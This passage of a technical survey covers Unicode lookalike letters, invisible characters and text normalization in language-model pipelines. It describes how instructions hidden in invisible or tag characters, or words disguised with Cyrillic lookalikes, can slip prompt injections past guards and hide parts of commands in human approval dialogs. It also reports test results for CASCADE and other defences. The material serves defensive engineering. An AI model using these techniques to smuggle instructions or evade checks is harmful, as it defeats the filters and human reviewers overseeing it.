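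Liu and colleagues searched more comprehensively, extracting 1,472,836 internationalized names from about 154.6 million in the registries' own lists for .com, .net, .org and 53 internationalized endings. They drew each name as an image and compared it with the names of the 1,000 most popular sites, using the structural similarity score that paultendo later used for single characters. They set the threshold at 0.95 after looking at sample pairs themselves.

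This produced 1,516 lookalikes, about one internationalized name in a thousand, and 91 of them looked identical to the real name. The researchers had ownership records for 1,111 and could trace only 73 to the companies being imitated. Most of the others seemed idle. In a sample of 100, 34 did not lead anywhere, 16 were for sale, 14 were parked and 11 showed test pages. The researchers also found one live imitation of the payment service Alipay that security companies had already blacklisted.

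They also looked at how many more lookalikes people could register. Changing a single letter in each of the 1,000 popular names gave 42,671 convincing lookalikes, of which only 237 were taken. They then tried to buy ten lookalikes through GoDaddy, and every request succeeded. The sample is small, but it suggests that neither the registrar nor the registry was checking new names against famous ones.

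*DomainScouter* (Chiba, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2019) covered 4.4 million internationalized names under 570 top-level domains. The system gives each deceptive name a score estimating how many users it would mislead. The study found many names aimed at brands outside the English-speaking world, which a list of globally popular sites can easily miss. It is seven years old, and the data from Liu and colleagues are older, so neither reliably shows how many lookalikes exist today.

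### Names outside a registry's control

Each registry sets its own policy. In its guidelines, ICANN (2018) requires registries to block the variants of a name or reserve them for the same owner, and it publishes reference rules for reviewing the tables of generic domains such as .org. But Sullivan (2018) pointed out on a mailing list that ICANN has no contract with most country registries and "just can't make rules for the whole DNS". According to Schappo, Samoa's .ws registry accepted almost anything in 2015, including emoji.

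Registries also do not control the labels that owners add in front of their names. The owner of example.com can create any number of names ending in .example.com without asking Verisign. Some companies let the public create names under a domain they own, and Miao and colleagues found that 29 of 34 such providers did not check the labels. Registries' lists leave out names created this way, so Liu and colleagues could not count them.

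### Usernames, tools and agents

A service that issues its own names, such as usernames or the names of tools and software agents that a language model can call, is in the same position as a registry. It has a complete list of existing names and can refuse a new one before anybody relies on it. Davies and Freytag note that their file format also works for identifiers other than domain names.

Such a service could allow only a limited set of characters, require each name to use one script, and store an index label or skeleton for each name. If someone tried to add a tool called "pаyments" with a Cyrillic а, the script check would reject it. If someone tried a lookalike that used only one script, its label or skeleton would match a stored one. These rules would prevent some people from using their real names. The Unicode Consortium suggests an appeal process for names that contain restricted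 characters.

The bank cannot refuse its customers' messages this way, because people have many good reasons to use unusual characters in ordinary text. It can still be strict about the names inside a message. If a model's tool call contains a name with a Cyrillic letter, and no tool has exactly that name, the software can block the call without evaluating the rest of the text.

A service that lets customers name their own agents needs to apply its checks to those names too, or it will have the same gap as the subdomain providers. Setting the rules before issuing the first name is also much easier than changing them later, as EURid's three-year move of its Greek names shows.

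## Invisible characters: which to remove and which to keep

Registries can refuse almost every invisible character because few domain names need one. But Persian, Sinhala and several other languages need invisible characters to spell common words, so a filter that deletes them all from messages changes what people wrote.

### What invisible characters are for

| Family | Code points | Ordinary use |
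|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other scripts that don't put spaces between words |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | Prevents a line break |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | Control how neighbouring letters connect; the joiner also combines emoji |
| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Put text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with Latin letters in the right order on screen |
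| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | Form the flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choose a form of the character before them, such as a particular shape of a Chinese character in a Japanese surname |
| Private-use characters | U+E000–U+F8FF and two larger ranges | Logos, icons and letters that Unicode lacks |

Tag characters were originally invisible labels for the language of a text, according to Amazon Web Services' September 2025 post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Most flag emoji consist of two special letters, such as U and S. The flag of England instead consists of a black flag followed by tag characters for the region and a closing tag.

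Bidirectional controls correct the display order of text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. In a Hebrew sentence, for example, the programming language name C++ can appear as ++C, and an invisible left-to-right mark after it fixes this. A mark affects only its neighbours, but the other controls can reorder everything up to a closing character. The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends that marks be the only bidirectional controls allowed in an email sender's display name, because the others could rearrange the address that follows. It also suggests that email programs put one kind of control, the isolate, around each part of an address so that the parts can't mix on screen.

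Private-use characters are not strictly invisible. Unicode gives them no meaning, so their appearance depends on the font. If the font has no glyph for one, it usually appears as an empty box. Apple's fonts show the company's logo at U+F8FF. Many websites use these characters for icons, so text copied from a web page may include some by accident.

### Text that only the model reads

An invisible character in a domain name can make a person mistake one name for another. In a message to a language model, a series of invisible characters can also carry text that people can't see. The tokenizer may turn the characters into tokens, and the model may work out what they spell.

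Microsoft (2025) lists non-printing Unicode characters and white text on a white background among the ways to hide instructions in a web page that a user asks a model to summarize. AWS gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to summarize an ordinary-looking message that also contains an invisible instruction to delete the whole inbox.

AWS's scenario is hypothetical, but Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that some models follow instructions hidden in invisible characters. They rarely did so without help, but often did when they could run code and the prompt told them about the hidden text. All five models tested are older than today's leading ones.

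GitHub's coding agent starts work when a project's maintainer assigns it an issue (a written request or bug report). If the issue contains invisible instructions, the maintainer has approved something they never saw. GitHub therefore tries to remove invisible text before passing the issue to the agent, so that the agent receives only what the maintainer could read.

Invisible characters can also mislead a person checking a model's proposed actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve a command before running it. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026), version 2.1.223 fixed a bug in which tabs or invisible characters could hide part of a command in the approval dialog.

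### Words that need a joiner

Persian uses Arabic letters, which change shape when they connect to their neighbours. A zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting without adding a space. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a Persian word means "a letter" with a non-joiner before its last two characters and "names of" without it.

In many South Asian scripts, each consonant carries a vowel by default, and a sign called a virama removes it. The consonant may then merge with the next one into a single shape, called a conjunct. Non-joiners and joiners control whether and how the consonants merge.

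| Word | Code points | Without the invisible character |
|---|---|---|
| "A letter" in Persian | 0646 0627 0645 0647 **200C** 0627 06CC | means "names of" |
| "Eyewitness" in Malayalam | 0D26 0D43 0D15 0D4D **200C** 0D38 0D3E 0D15 0D4D 0D37 0D3F | incorrect form |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | 0DC1 0DCA **200D** 0DBB 0DD3 0020 0DBD 0D82 0D9A 0DCF | "Sri" has an unacceptable shape |

The Sinhala name also contains an ordinary space. The Unicode Consortium notes that the name remains legible without the space but is not acceptable without the joiner. Removing invisible characters during cleaning therefore damages this name more than removing spaces.

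The Persian case is worse because the result is a correct word with a different meaning. A model could often guess the intended word from the rest of the sentence. But if the word stands alone in a form or spreadsheet, neither the model nor a clerk can tell that something is missing.

### Rules A1, A2 and B

Since version 15.0, Unicode's default list of characters for identifiers has excluded joiners and non-joiners. But the Unicode Consortium also says that a blanket ban makes it impossible to write some common words correctly. Software that wants to accept the two characters can do so under three rules, each of which describes the characters that must surround them:

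- A1 permits a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect. The pattern is `$LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ`. Here `$LJ` is a letter that connects to the next one, `$RJ` is a letter that connects to the previous one, and `$T*` is any number of marks that don't interrupt the connection.
- A2 permits a non-joiner after a virama, between two consonants that could merge. The pattern is `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L`, where `$L` is a letter, `$V` is a virama, and `$M*` and `$M₁*` allow for other marks.
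- B permits a joiner after a virama. The pattern is `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)`, and the last part means that a dependent vowel sign must not come next.

The surrounding characters must also be in NFC and belong to one script, not counting characters that all scripts share.

The Persian word passes A1, because the letter before the non-joiner connects forwards and the letter after it connects backwards. The Malayalam word passes A2 and the Sinhala one passes B. No rule permits a non-joiner in the middle of "transfer", because Latin letters don't connect in this way and English has no virama.

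None of the rules allows two of these characters (joiners or non-joiners) in a row. This leaves little room to hide a sentence, which takes many invisible characters. The rules also take almost no compute, since the software only has to check the few places where a joiner or non-joiner appears.

IDNA2008 has looser rules, which accept either character after any virama. Any name that passes A1, A2 and B therefore also passes those.

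### Where the rules fall short

Tamil uses these characters in only one case, but the rules also permit them in many Tamil sequences where they have no visible effect. The Unicode Consortium suggests that software for Tamil explicitly allow that one case and forbid the rest.

The rules also disallow some joiners that change how text looks. In some scripts, a joiner before a virama has this effect, and the Unicode Consortium has not decided whether the difference is important enough to keep.

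The rules are also harder for a guard to use because they are for identifiers. They cover the language of newspapers, street signs and company names, but not teaching materials. Someone who teaches Persian may type a joiner after a letter to show the letter's connected form by itself, and none of the three rules allows that. Nobody needs this in a domain name, but a teacher could easily put it in a prompt.

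The rules also don't cover emoji. The family emoji is a man, a woman, a girl and a boy with three joiners between them, and without the joiners it displays as four separate people. The male health worker emoji is a man joined to a medical symbol. To keep these intact, a filter can look up the list of emoji sequences that Unicode publishes, but it will break new emoji until somebody updates its copy of the list. It could instead keep any joiner between two emoji, which needs no list but also keeps joiners between emoji that no font combines.

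### Three policies for one message

Suppose a customer's message to the bank contains all the items in the table below, and the bank cleans it before the model reads it. The bank could remove every format character, a Unicode category that includes joiners, zero-width spaces, bidirectional controls and tag characters. It could remove only the characters on a list, which here contains the zero-width characters and the bidirectional controls other than marks. Or it could keep invisible characters only in permitted contexts, defined by A1, A2 and B for letters, by Unicode's published sequences for emoji and variation selectors, and by the email rule for bidirectional controls.

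| Part of the message | Remove every format character | Remove by list | Keep in permitted contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A letter" in Persian | becomes "names of" | becomes "names of" | intact |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | misshapen | misshapen | intact |
| Family emoji | four separate people | four separate people | intact |
| Flag of England | plain black flag | intact | intact |
| C++ in a Hebrew sentence, with a left-to-right mark | may appear as ++C | intact | intact |
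| "transfer" with a zero-width space inside | repaired | repaired | repaired |
| Tag characters that belong to no flag | gone | still there | gone |
| Variation selectors after English letters | still there | still there | gone |

A filter that removes every format character still misses variation selectors and private-use characters, which are in other Unicode categories. It also removes a few visible characters, such as the sign that marks the end of a verse in the Quran (U+06DD). An engineer who tested the filter only on English text would not see this damage.

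The list in the table harms Persian and Sinhala just as much, and it misses any family that its author left out. But anyone can read it and know exactly what it deletes. An engineer can also take the two joiners off it, though somebody could then use them to split the word "transfer".

The contextual policy preserves more legitimate text than the other policies, but it needs more code and up-to-date tables. As described, it also deletes the zero-width spaces in Khmer text, so the bank would need another rule for scripts that use them. A search for a Tamil phrase can still miss a copy with an extra non-joiner that the rules permit, so the search should ignore joiners.

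That search can run on a comparison copy, where losing a joiner is less serious because nobody reads the copy. Unicode's skeleton, for example, deletes all characters that normally display as nothing. But if the model still receives the original, it also receives any hidden instructions. To prevent that, the bank has to clean the text the model reads or refuse the message.

Graves warned that stripping every zero-width character would break Indic scripts and emoji, and recommended that filters look for the specific patterns that hidden messages use. This would leave ordinary joiners alone, but it would catch only patterns the defender already knows, whereas the contextual policy doesn't depend on how the message is encoded.

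### What vendors remove

AWS publishes sample code in Java and Python that deletes tag characters before text reaches a model. The code keeps joiners, so Persian and Sinhala text stays intact. AWS accepts that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales may turn into plain black flags, and considers this unimportant for most businesses.

The post also explains why a popular Java solution fails. Java stores a tag character as two units called surrogates. If a message has stray surrogates on either side of a tag character, deleting that character can join them into a new tag character. The deletion is therefore not idempotent, like the function that let people take over Spotify accounts. AWS's version repeats the deletion until nothing changes. It also removes stray surrogates, because many models can recombine two adjacent ones.

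The corrected Java code checks only the last 16 bits of each code point when it tests for stray surrogates, so it also wrongly deletes 2,048 rare but visible Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, can block such messages instead of cleaning them. In its Guardrails feature, they describe a forbidden topic in words and add sample phrases. AWS advises testing this on normal traffic for false positives. One set of samples needs particular care because AWS presents its five surrogate pairs as tag characters, but all five encode variation selectors from the range used in Japanese surnames.

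Bedrock's customers have to set up such defences themselves. AWS's *Prompt injection security* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. Amazon provides a secure database, but the customer has to write an application that handles input safely, and AWS says responsibility is divided the same way for models.

GitHub removes more characters. Its *Add Unicode hardening to markdown sanitization functions* (February 2026), a code change written by its AI coding agent, deletes zero-width spaces, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, the word joiner and all bidirectional controls except the marks, and turns fullwidth letters into ordinary ones. An automated reviewer pointed out that deleting joiners would break family and profession emoji. The change's tests missed this because they used only simple emoji, such as a waving hand, which contain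 no joiners. The reviewer suggested keeping joiners between emoji or documenting the loss, but didn't mention Persian or Sinhala.

The reviewer also faulted the function for applying NFC first and converting fullwidth letters last. NFC cannot merge a fullwidth A with a combining accent, so the later conversion leaves an ordinary A followed by a separate accent. A second run would merge them, so the function is not idempotent. Deleting a joiner between a letter and its accent has the same effect. The reviewer suggested running NFC at the end.

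The function belongs to GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents automatically when something happens in a project. In GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the cleaning happens before the agent sees any issue or comment, along with other steps such as limiting the text to half a megabyte. GitHub says it also filters hidden characters for the separate Copilot cloud agent, and gives HTML comments, which browsers don't display, as an example.

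Since May 2025, GitHub has shown a warning on any file on its website that contains hidden Unicode text, instead of removing the text. GitHub (2025) advises opening the file in an editor that highlights the characters and checking whether they are necessary. This leaves a Persian translation or a customer's code unchanged, but it depends on somebody reading the warning. An agent that downloads the file may never see it.

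Zscaler, a network-security company, cleans what its tools return to an agent, because an attacker could hide instructions in fields that customers' administrators can edit, such as group descriptions. According to Zscaler's *Output sanitization*, the software strips zero-width joiners, zero-width non-joiners, zero-width spaces and all bidirectional controls from every string in every result. This is reasonable for short descriptions in English, but it could change the meaning of group names written in Persian.

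## Where normalization belongs in a language model pipeline

Normalizing a message protects only the programs that read it afterwards. In a product built on a language model, several programs and at least one person may read the same message, and each may get a different version of it.

### The path of a message

Suppose the bank now has an AI assistant that can prepare payments, and a customer asks it for a wire transfer but types "trаnsfer" with a Cyrillic а.

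| Stage | What it works on | How its version can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Bytes from the network | A careless decoder drops or merges characters |
| Guard | The message or a normalized copy | The copy may lack characters that the model receives |
| Tokenizer | Whatever the application passes on | The tokenizer may apply a normalization of its own |
| Model | Token numbers | The model usually works out the intended word from context |
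| Tool call | Text that the model writes | The model may keep the Cyrillic letter or correct it |
| Human approval | Glyphs on a screen | Both spellings look the same, and hidden characters don't show |

Engineers can easily forget to normalize tool calls, because the model writes that text itself. If a payee's name contains a Cyrillic letter, the model may copy the letter or replace it with its Latin lookalike. The payment software compares code points, so at most one of the two spellings will match its records. The clerk who approves the payment sees the same name either way.

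Text from a web page enters the prompt after the guard has screened the customer's message. If the assistant looks up a fee schedule, a program downloads the page, extracts the text from the HTML, cuts it into chunks and inserts the relevant ones into the prompt. The guard should screen the extracted text rather than the raw HTML, because HTML can represent any character as a numeric code, which the extraction step decodes. The page's address needs a separate check, because models will fetch pages from lookalike addresses.

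In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) put checks on the user's input, the retrieved documents and the model's response. Without checks, 71.4% of attacks succeeded, averaged over GPT-4o and two smaller models. The input check alone cut this to 44.2%, and all three together cut it to 11.3%. This is good evidence for placing a check wherever new text enters. The false positive rates are harder to believe, because the full system's rate (4.8%) was lower than the input check's alone (5.1%), even though a later check cannot unblock a harmless message that the input check has already blocked.

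The published algorithm normalizes the user's input but not retrieved chunks, which it also scans with a shorter list of patterns. A disguised phrase would probably have a better chance of evading the filter in a retrieved web page than in a user's message.

### What tokenizers normalize

Many language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A common word such as "transfer" can become a single token. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, represents the Latin a as one byte (61) and the Cyrillic а as two (D0 B0). Those two bytes hardly ever appeared between "tr" and "nsfer" in the training text, so no merge covers the whole word when it is spelled with the Cyrillic а, and the tokenizer splits it into smaller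 tokens. According to paultendo, a 2024 study by Creo and Pudasaini found that replacing 10% of the characters in a text changed 70% of its tokens in an OpenAI tokenizer.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, list how 14 published tokenizers treat Unicode:

| Normalization | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| None | GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Tekken, BLOOM, Comma, mBERT, ByT5 |
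| NFC | Qwen3, Aya |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | XGLM |

Anthropic has not published details of its tokenizer since Claude 3, so how Claude's tokenizer handles normalization is unknown. No tokenizer in the table maps the Cyrillic а to the Latin a, because no Unicode normalization form does.

If a tokenizer doesn't normalize its input, the two encodings of é can become different tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of the cost of processing African languages, warns that a tokenizer trained on inconsistently encoded text might need up to twice as many tokens for scripts with many diacritics. The study therefore converts all its text to NFC before counting tokens.

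Altıntaş and colleagues also trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked each model simple questions, then asked them again with the text altered. When they used Unicode's styled letters, such as circled ones, 13 of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 11%, because that tokenizer applies NFKC, which turns styled letters into ordinary ones. NFKC also turns ² into 2, so the tokenizer cannot represent the difference between them. The models had about a billion parameters, but larger commercial-scale models that the researchers tested were only modestly more robust.

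A guard that is itself a language model also has its own tokenizer. The mBERT tokenizer removes or converts zero-width characters, while GPT-4o's keeps them as tokens. If a bank put an mBERT-based guard in front of GPT-4o, some hidden characters would reach GPT-4o but not the guard, even if the application passed the same string to both.

### A test with altered contracts

*The new DDoS* (paultendo, 2026) tested whether lookalike letters would make language models misread documents. The main models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the documents were a software licence, a consulting contract and a set of hospital discharge instructions, all written for the test.

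In the consulting contract, paultendo altered words whose loss would reverse a clause, such as the "not" in "shall not be limited". Both models interpreted every altered word correctly in all five runs. They also got the key clause right in all three runs after paultendo replaced 57% of the lowercase letters. Both models correctly read all 28 uses of "not" in the discharge instructions. A rule that searched for "not" would have missed the altered ones.

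The rule needs an exact sequence of code points, while the model can use the rest of the sentence. Models also fail when the task depends on exact matching. In a study of automated stock trading that paultendo cites, lookalike letters stopped FinBERT, a small model for financial text, from linking 99.1% of altered headlines to the right company.

The contract test took one day and a little over 130 calls. Contracts and medical instructions are also formulaic, which makes a damaged word easier to guess. Only one measure changed. Sonnet listed an average of 26.2 of 30 risk terms in the clean licence, 22.0 after three substitutions and 28.0 after twelve. This is probably noise, since the heavier alteration gave the better score, but a test this small couldn't rule out a small effect. Both models are now behind the leading ones.

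The models read through the lookalike characters more reliably than they reported them. When asked to review the consulting contract, GPT-5.2 never mentioned the substitutions, and Sonnet mentioned them in four runs out of five. Both found them when asked directly whether someone had manipulated the text. Any alert should therefore come from a separate check. Substitution also cost money, lengthening one document from 881 tokens to 4,567 for GPT-5.2. When paultendo surrounded a clean contract with lookalike gibberish, Sonnet refused to analyse it every time.

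### Four designs

The simplest design normalizes the text once and gives the result to every later component. Ahmed and colleagues do this with the user's input, so the pattern check, the classifier, the document search and the model all work from the normalized version. The check-then-use rule then holds unless something changes the text after the check. Their algorithm sometimes does this by replacing a suspicious passage with a placeholder after both input checks have run. The model then receives text that neither check examined. Running the checks again fixes this.

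*enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, also rewrites outside text before it enters a prompt. Its function removes all joiners, which damages Persian and Sinhala, and later inserts a zero-width character before any line of three backticks. Without that character, such a line could end a quoted block early and make the rest of a web page look like part of the instructions. Many cleaning functions, including GitHub's and Zscaler's, delete zero-width characters, so running one afterwards would undo this protection.

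Alternatively, the guard can check a comparison copy while the model receives the original. The documentation for translit, a Python library for converting text between scripts, recommends this for matching text against a policy. To make the copy, the library applies NFKC, a lookalike table and case folding, among other steps, which turn the Russian Москва ("Moscow") into "mocĸвa". This is harmless in a copy used only for matching, but it would be a serious error in the prompt. The library does not change digits, so "gpt-4o" stays intact.

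With this design, the verdict still covers what the model reads if N(M(x)) = N(x), where N makes the copy and M is whatever happens to the original later. When M is a tokenizer's normalization, an N that starts with NFKC satisfies this condition for tokenizers that apply NFC or NFKC, because NFKC gives the same result after either of them. An N that applies only NFC fails with XGLM's tokenizer. Only three of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined normalize to NFC or NFKC, although the documentation assumes that modern tokenizers already do.

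The condition doesn't protect against hidden text, which the application has to remove from the original before it makes any copies.

A guard can also score several copies and combine the results, typically by acting if any copy matches. The copies can include the model's own input and the version that a tokenizer or database will produce later. The check-then-use rule then holds because the guard has checked each version that will be used. Scoring several copies can produce more false positives. If each of four copies alone would trigger on 2% of harmless messages, the combination triggers on between 2% and 8%, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.

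Finally, the software can flag a doubtful message and ask a person about it. In Metere's framework, an agent submits certain actions to a queue and waits for a human to allow or deny them. Since the clerk can't see the disguise, the software should mark the Cyrillic letter and show its code point. It must also carry out exactly what it displayed, because if it normalized the payee's name after the approval, it could pay somebody the clerk had not approved.

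### CASCADE and its audit

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, first published in April 2026. CASCADE screens text that could enter a language model through outside tools called using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such calls. It scores several copies of the text and refers cases to people.

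The rule layer normalizes each input with NFKD, converts lookalike letters to Latin, maps digits used as letters back to letters, and decodes common encodings. It then runs 93 patterns over four views of the text: the original, the normalized version, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lowercase. A later stage measures the text's similarity to 565 reference texts, and a policy stage decides whether to allow the text, block it, or send it to a person. Optionally, a Llama 3 model running locally reviews some of the doubtful cases first.

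The test set had 3,479 malicious texts and 1,521 harmless ones.

| Configuration | Malicious texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | All texts sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 patterns over four views | 61.1% | 6.1% | none |
| Full pipeline without Llama 3 | 94.8% | 11.7% | 68.5% |
| Full pipeline with Llama 3 | 94.8% | 11.7% | 38.6% |

The pipeline's high detection rate includes texts it only referred to human reviewers. Without Llama 3, the pipeline referred more than two thirds of all texts and blocked only 0.8% of the malicious ones by itself. Adding Llama 3 reduced the number of referrals, but it took about 2.5 seconds for each text it reviewed, and the share of harmless texts blocked without human review rose from 1.5% to 4.7%.

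The audit also found that the pipeline used a different rule module from the 93-pattern engine. This module flagged 52.7% of harmless texts, most of which later stages cleared. So only the first row gives results for the four views, and none of the configurations shows how much each view contributed. The first version of the paper had reported the rule engine's results as those of the whole system.

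Nearly two thirds of the test texts were other texts placed inside one of five standard wrappers, and the researchers had used different wrappers for malicious and harmless texts. A rule based only on the wrapper would have caught 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false positives, outperforming the 93 patterns. On distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline flagged 85.8% of the malicious ones and 21.1% of the harmless ones, while the pattern engine flagged 43.5% and 6.0%.

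Two faults in the pipeline are versions of the check-then-use problem. One check was meant to inspect the model's responses, but the pipeline ran it on the first 100 characters of the input. When the pipeline ran without Llama 3, this check caused all 23 blocks of harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The blocking threshold also changed after a warm-up period, so the pipeline blocked some texts early in the run and only referred identical texts later.

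Of the test texts, 77.4% were pure ASCII, and much of the rest was lookalike tests and typographic characters, so the results provide little evidence of how often the rules would flag ordinary Russian or Greek. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all this. Few other developers of such defences report how much traffic they send to people, which could matter more to a bank than the detection rate.

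### A reference procedure

The procedure below combines a comparison copy with several views. It makes as few changes as possible to the model's input text and does the aggressive folding in copies that only the guard receives.

1. Decode the bytes once, as strict UTF-8. Undo any other encoding that a later component would undo, such as HTML's numeric codes, and make sure that nothing decodes the text again.
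2. Reject invalid byte sequences. Ask a user to resend the message. In a web page, put the visible replacement character U+FFFD where the invalid bytes were. Don't just delete them, because the text on either side would join up.
3. Apply NFC.
4. Remove invisible characters outside their permitted contexts, then apply NFC again, since a deletion can leave a letter next to its accent. Repeat until nothing changes. The result is the working text, and every later component receives exactly this.
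5. Make a comparison copy. Remove the remaining joiners, apply NFKC and fold case.
6. Make two more copies in which lookalikes become Latin letters, but only inside words that mix scripts. Fold case after the lookalikes in one copy and before them in the other, since each order misses some disguises.
7. Screen the working text and all three copies, and act if any of them matches. Otherwise pass on the working text.
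8. Record the Unicode version of every table, along with the original bytes and each character that the procedure removed or changed.

An engineer investigating a missed phrase a year later needs to know which tables the guard used, because older tables leave newer characters unchanged.

The next table shows two messages at each step. The English one contains a single Cyrillic а. The Russian one, which means "Please remove the litter from the stairwell", is harmless, and its й is encoded as two code points. The guard has rules for "wire transfer" and "cop".

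| Step | English message | Russian message |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Please make a wire trаnsfer | Уберите, пожалуйста, сор из подъезда |
| 1–2. Decode and validate | valid | valid |
| 3. NFC | unchanged | й becomes one code point |
| 4. Invisible characters | has none | has none |
| 5. NFKC and case folding | please make a wire trаnsfer, still with the Cyrillic а | уберите, пожалуйста, сор из подъезда |
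| 6. Lookalikes in mixed-script words | "trаnsfer" mixes scripts and becomes "transfer" | no mixed word, so no change |
| 7. Screening | "wire transfer" matches | nothing matches |
| Outcome | goes to a clerk, with the letter marked | the model receives it in Russian |

If the guard had compared skeletons, сор would have matched "cop".

A later NFC step, in a tokenizer or a database, leaves the working text unchanged. A tokenizer that applies NFKC changes it, but the guard has already screened NFKC copies. The procedure does not cover a later component that maps lookalikes or deletes joiners, so the bank would have to check whether it has one.

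Some genuine Russian words mix scripts, such as SMSка, a colloquial word for a text message. Step 6 changes its Cyrillic а to a Latin a, but only in the copies, which nobody reads. The program can find words with Unicode's word-boundary rules, as *The African Language Tax* does for all its languages. It needs another method for Thai and other scripts that don't put spaces between words.

A narrower lookalike table causes fewer false matches but misses more disguises. One option is the shortened list that paultendo made for usernames. Moe and Roald point out that Unicode also publishes a narrower file, intentional.txt, of characters that often look identical in typefaces that use a shared design across alphabets.

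The default setting of paultendo's library is stricter than step 6, because it folds lookalikes in any word that contains a Latin letter. It can therefore catch lookalikes within the Latin script, which a script check cannot detect. These made up 11 of the 14 pairs in one set from the contract test. But that set included ƙ, an ordinary letter of Hausa, and the Turkish İ, so the setting could also alter Hausa and Turkish words. For a tool that handles only English contracts, paultendo recommends folding every lookalike. This restored all the altered terms in the contract test, though the library's table included the same pairs that paultendo had used to alter them.

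### Names inside the pipeline

A language model pipeline handles short identifiers, such as web addresses, tool names and usernames, alongside ordinary text. The software can apply strict rules to these identifiers and reject any that break them, because identifiers don't need all the characters that prose in a language such as Persian does.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names use only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, so a name containing a Cyrillic lookalike letter breaks the rule. But according to the *tool_name_validation* documentation for the protocol's Python software, the validator reports violations as warnings. Whoever runs the pipeline has to turn those warnings into refusals.

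Different components may also have different rules. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, developers on OpenAI's forum reported that OpenAI's interface rejected tool names containing dots and names longer than 64 characters, while the protocol allows 128. A programmer might convert dots to underscores to get names accepted, but then "bank.pay" and "bank_pay" would become the same name. The check for duplicates should therefore run on the converted names.

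Metere's framework parses a web address, then compares its host name with a list of approved hosts. Standard web parsers convert international names to Punycode, so a Cyrillic imitation of an approved host becomes an xn-- name that isn't on the list. The comparison needs no table of lookalikes, and an approved list would have blocked the deceptive addresses that chat models fetched. The method suits an assistant that needs only a few sites, but not one that searches the whole web.

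Usernames are harder to restrict because people want to use their own names, but a service can check their scripts and skeletons as a registry would. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet security, warns that users can impersonate each other if a service allows every Unicode character. It says this has often happened on X and that internal messaging systems have the same weakness.

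Source code is also usually ASCII, and an AI coding agent may read and write it. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tightened their rules after a well-meaning person showed that a disguised character could get into the project. According to daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), an automatic test now fails any change that adds non-ASCII text, apart from a few approved sequences and files. Before turning it on, the developers had to replace the non-ASCII characters in their existing test files with escape codes, and they found that some had got there by mistake.

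## What normalization recovers in tests

The procedure above takes little compute, but only an experiment can show how much it improves a guard. Most experiments so far have used other text classifiers, such as hate-speech filters and detectors of machine-written essays.

### Early tests on classifiers

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested translation systems, toxic-comment filters and other language software on text that looked normal but had an unusual encoding. They inserted invisible characters, swapped in lookalike letters, and added control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. One change often made the output much worse, and three broke most of the systems. When they put a Cyrillic а in "paypal", Google Translate turned the name into the Russian word for "father".

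A search program chose the most damaging changes by querying each system repeatedly, so these results are closer to the worst case than to the effect of a typical odd message. Some systems were less fragile than others. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxic-comment filter, probably because its tokenizer discards them, but the other changes cut its performance by up to 75%. The researchers urged companies to sanitize text before a model reads it, as ordinary software does with other input. They considered lookalikes the hardest part, because somebody has to compile a mapping for them.

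*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normalizer developed at Meta. It removes characters that split a word, maps lookalikes and styled letters to ordinary ones, and restores swear words that people have censored with punctuation. It uses only string rules and processes about 77 texts a second on a server processor. The researchers used it to clean text for five hate-speech classifiers that others had already trained on deliberately difficult examples. That training had not prepared the classifiers for odd characters, since zero-width characters cut the accuracy of a hate-speech classifier to below 15%. The normalizer raised scores on disguised text by up to 49 points.

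A program had generated those disguises. The researchers then asked security specialists to write hate speech that would get past the classifiers, and gave them the normalizer's code for half of the session. On the 98 texts they wrote, the average score was 39.52% without the normalizer and 41.32% with it. Many of the specialists used misspellings or swapped letters for ordinary symbols, which the normalizer doesn't handle. A rise of less than two points doesn't support Bitton and colleagues' claim that the gains are sufficient even against people who adapt to the defence.

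### Disguising the harmless text too

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-written text on two collections of English documents, RAID and DetectRL. These detectors estimate who wrote a text from the way it is written, whereas safety guards judge whether it is harmful. But both read tokens, so changing characters can disrupt either.

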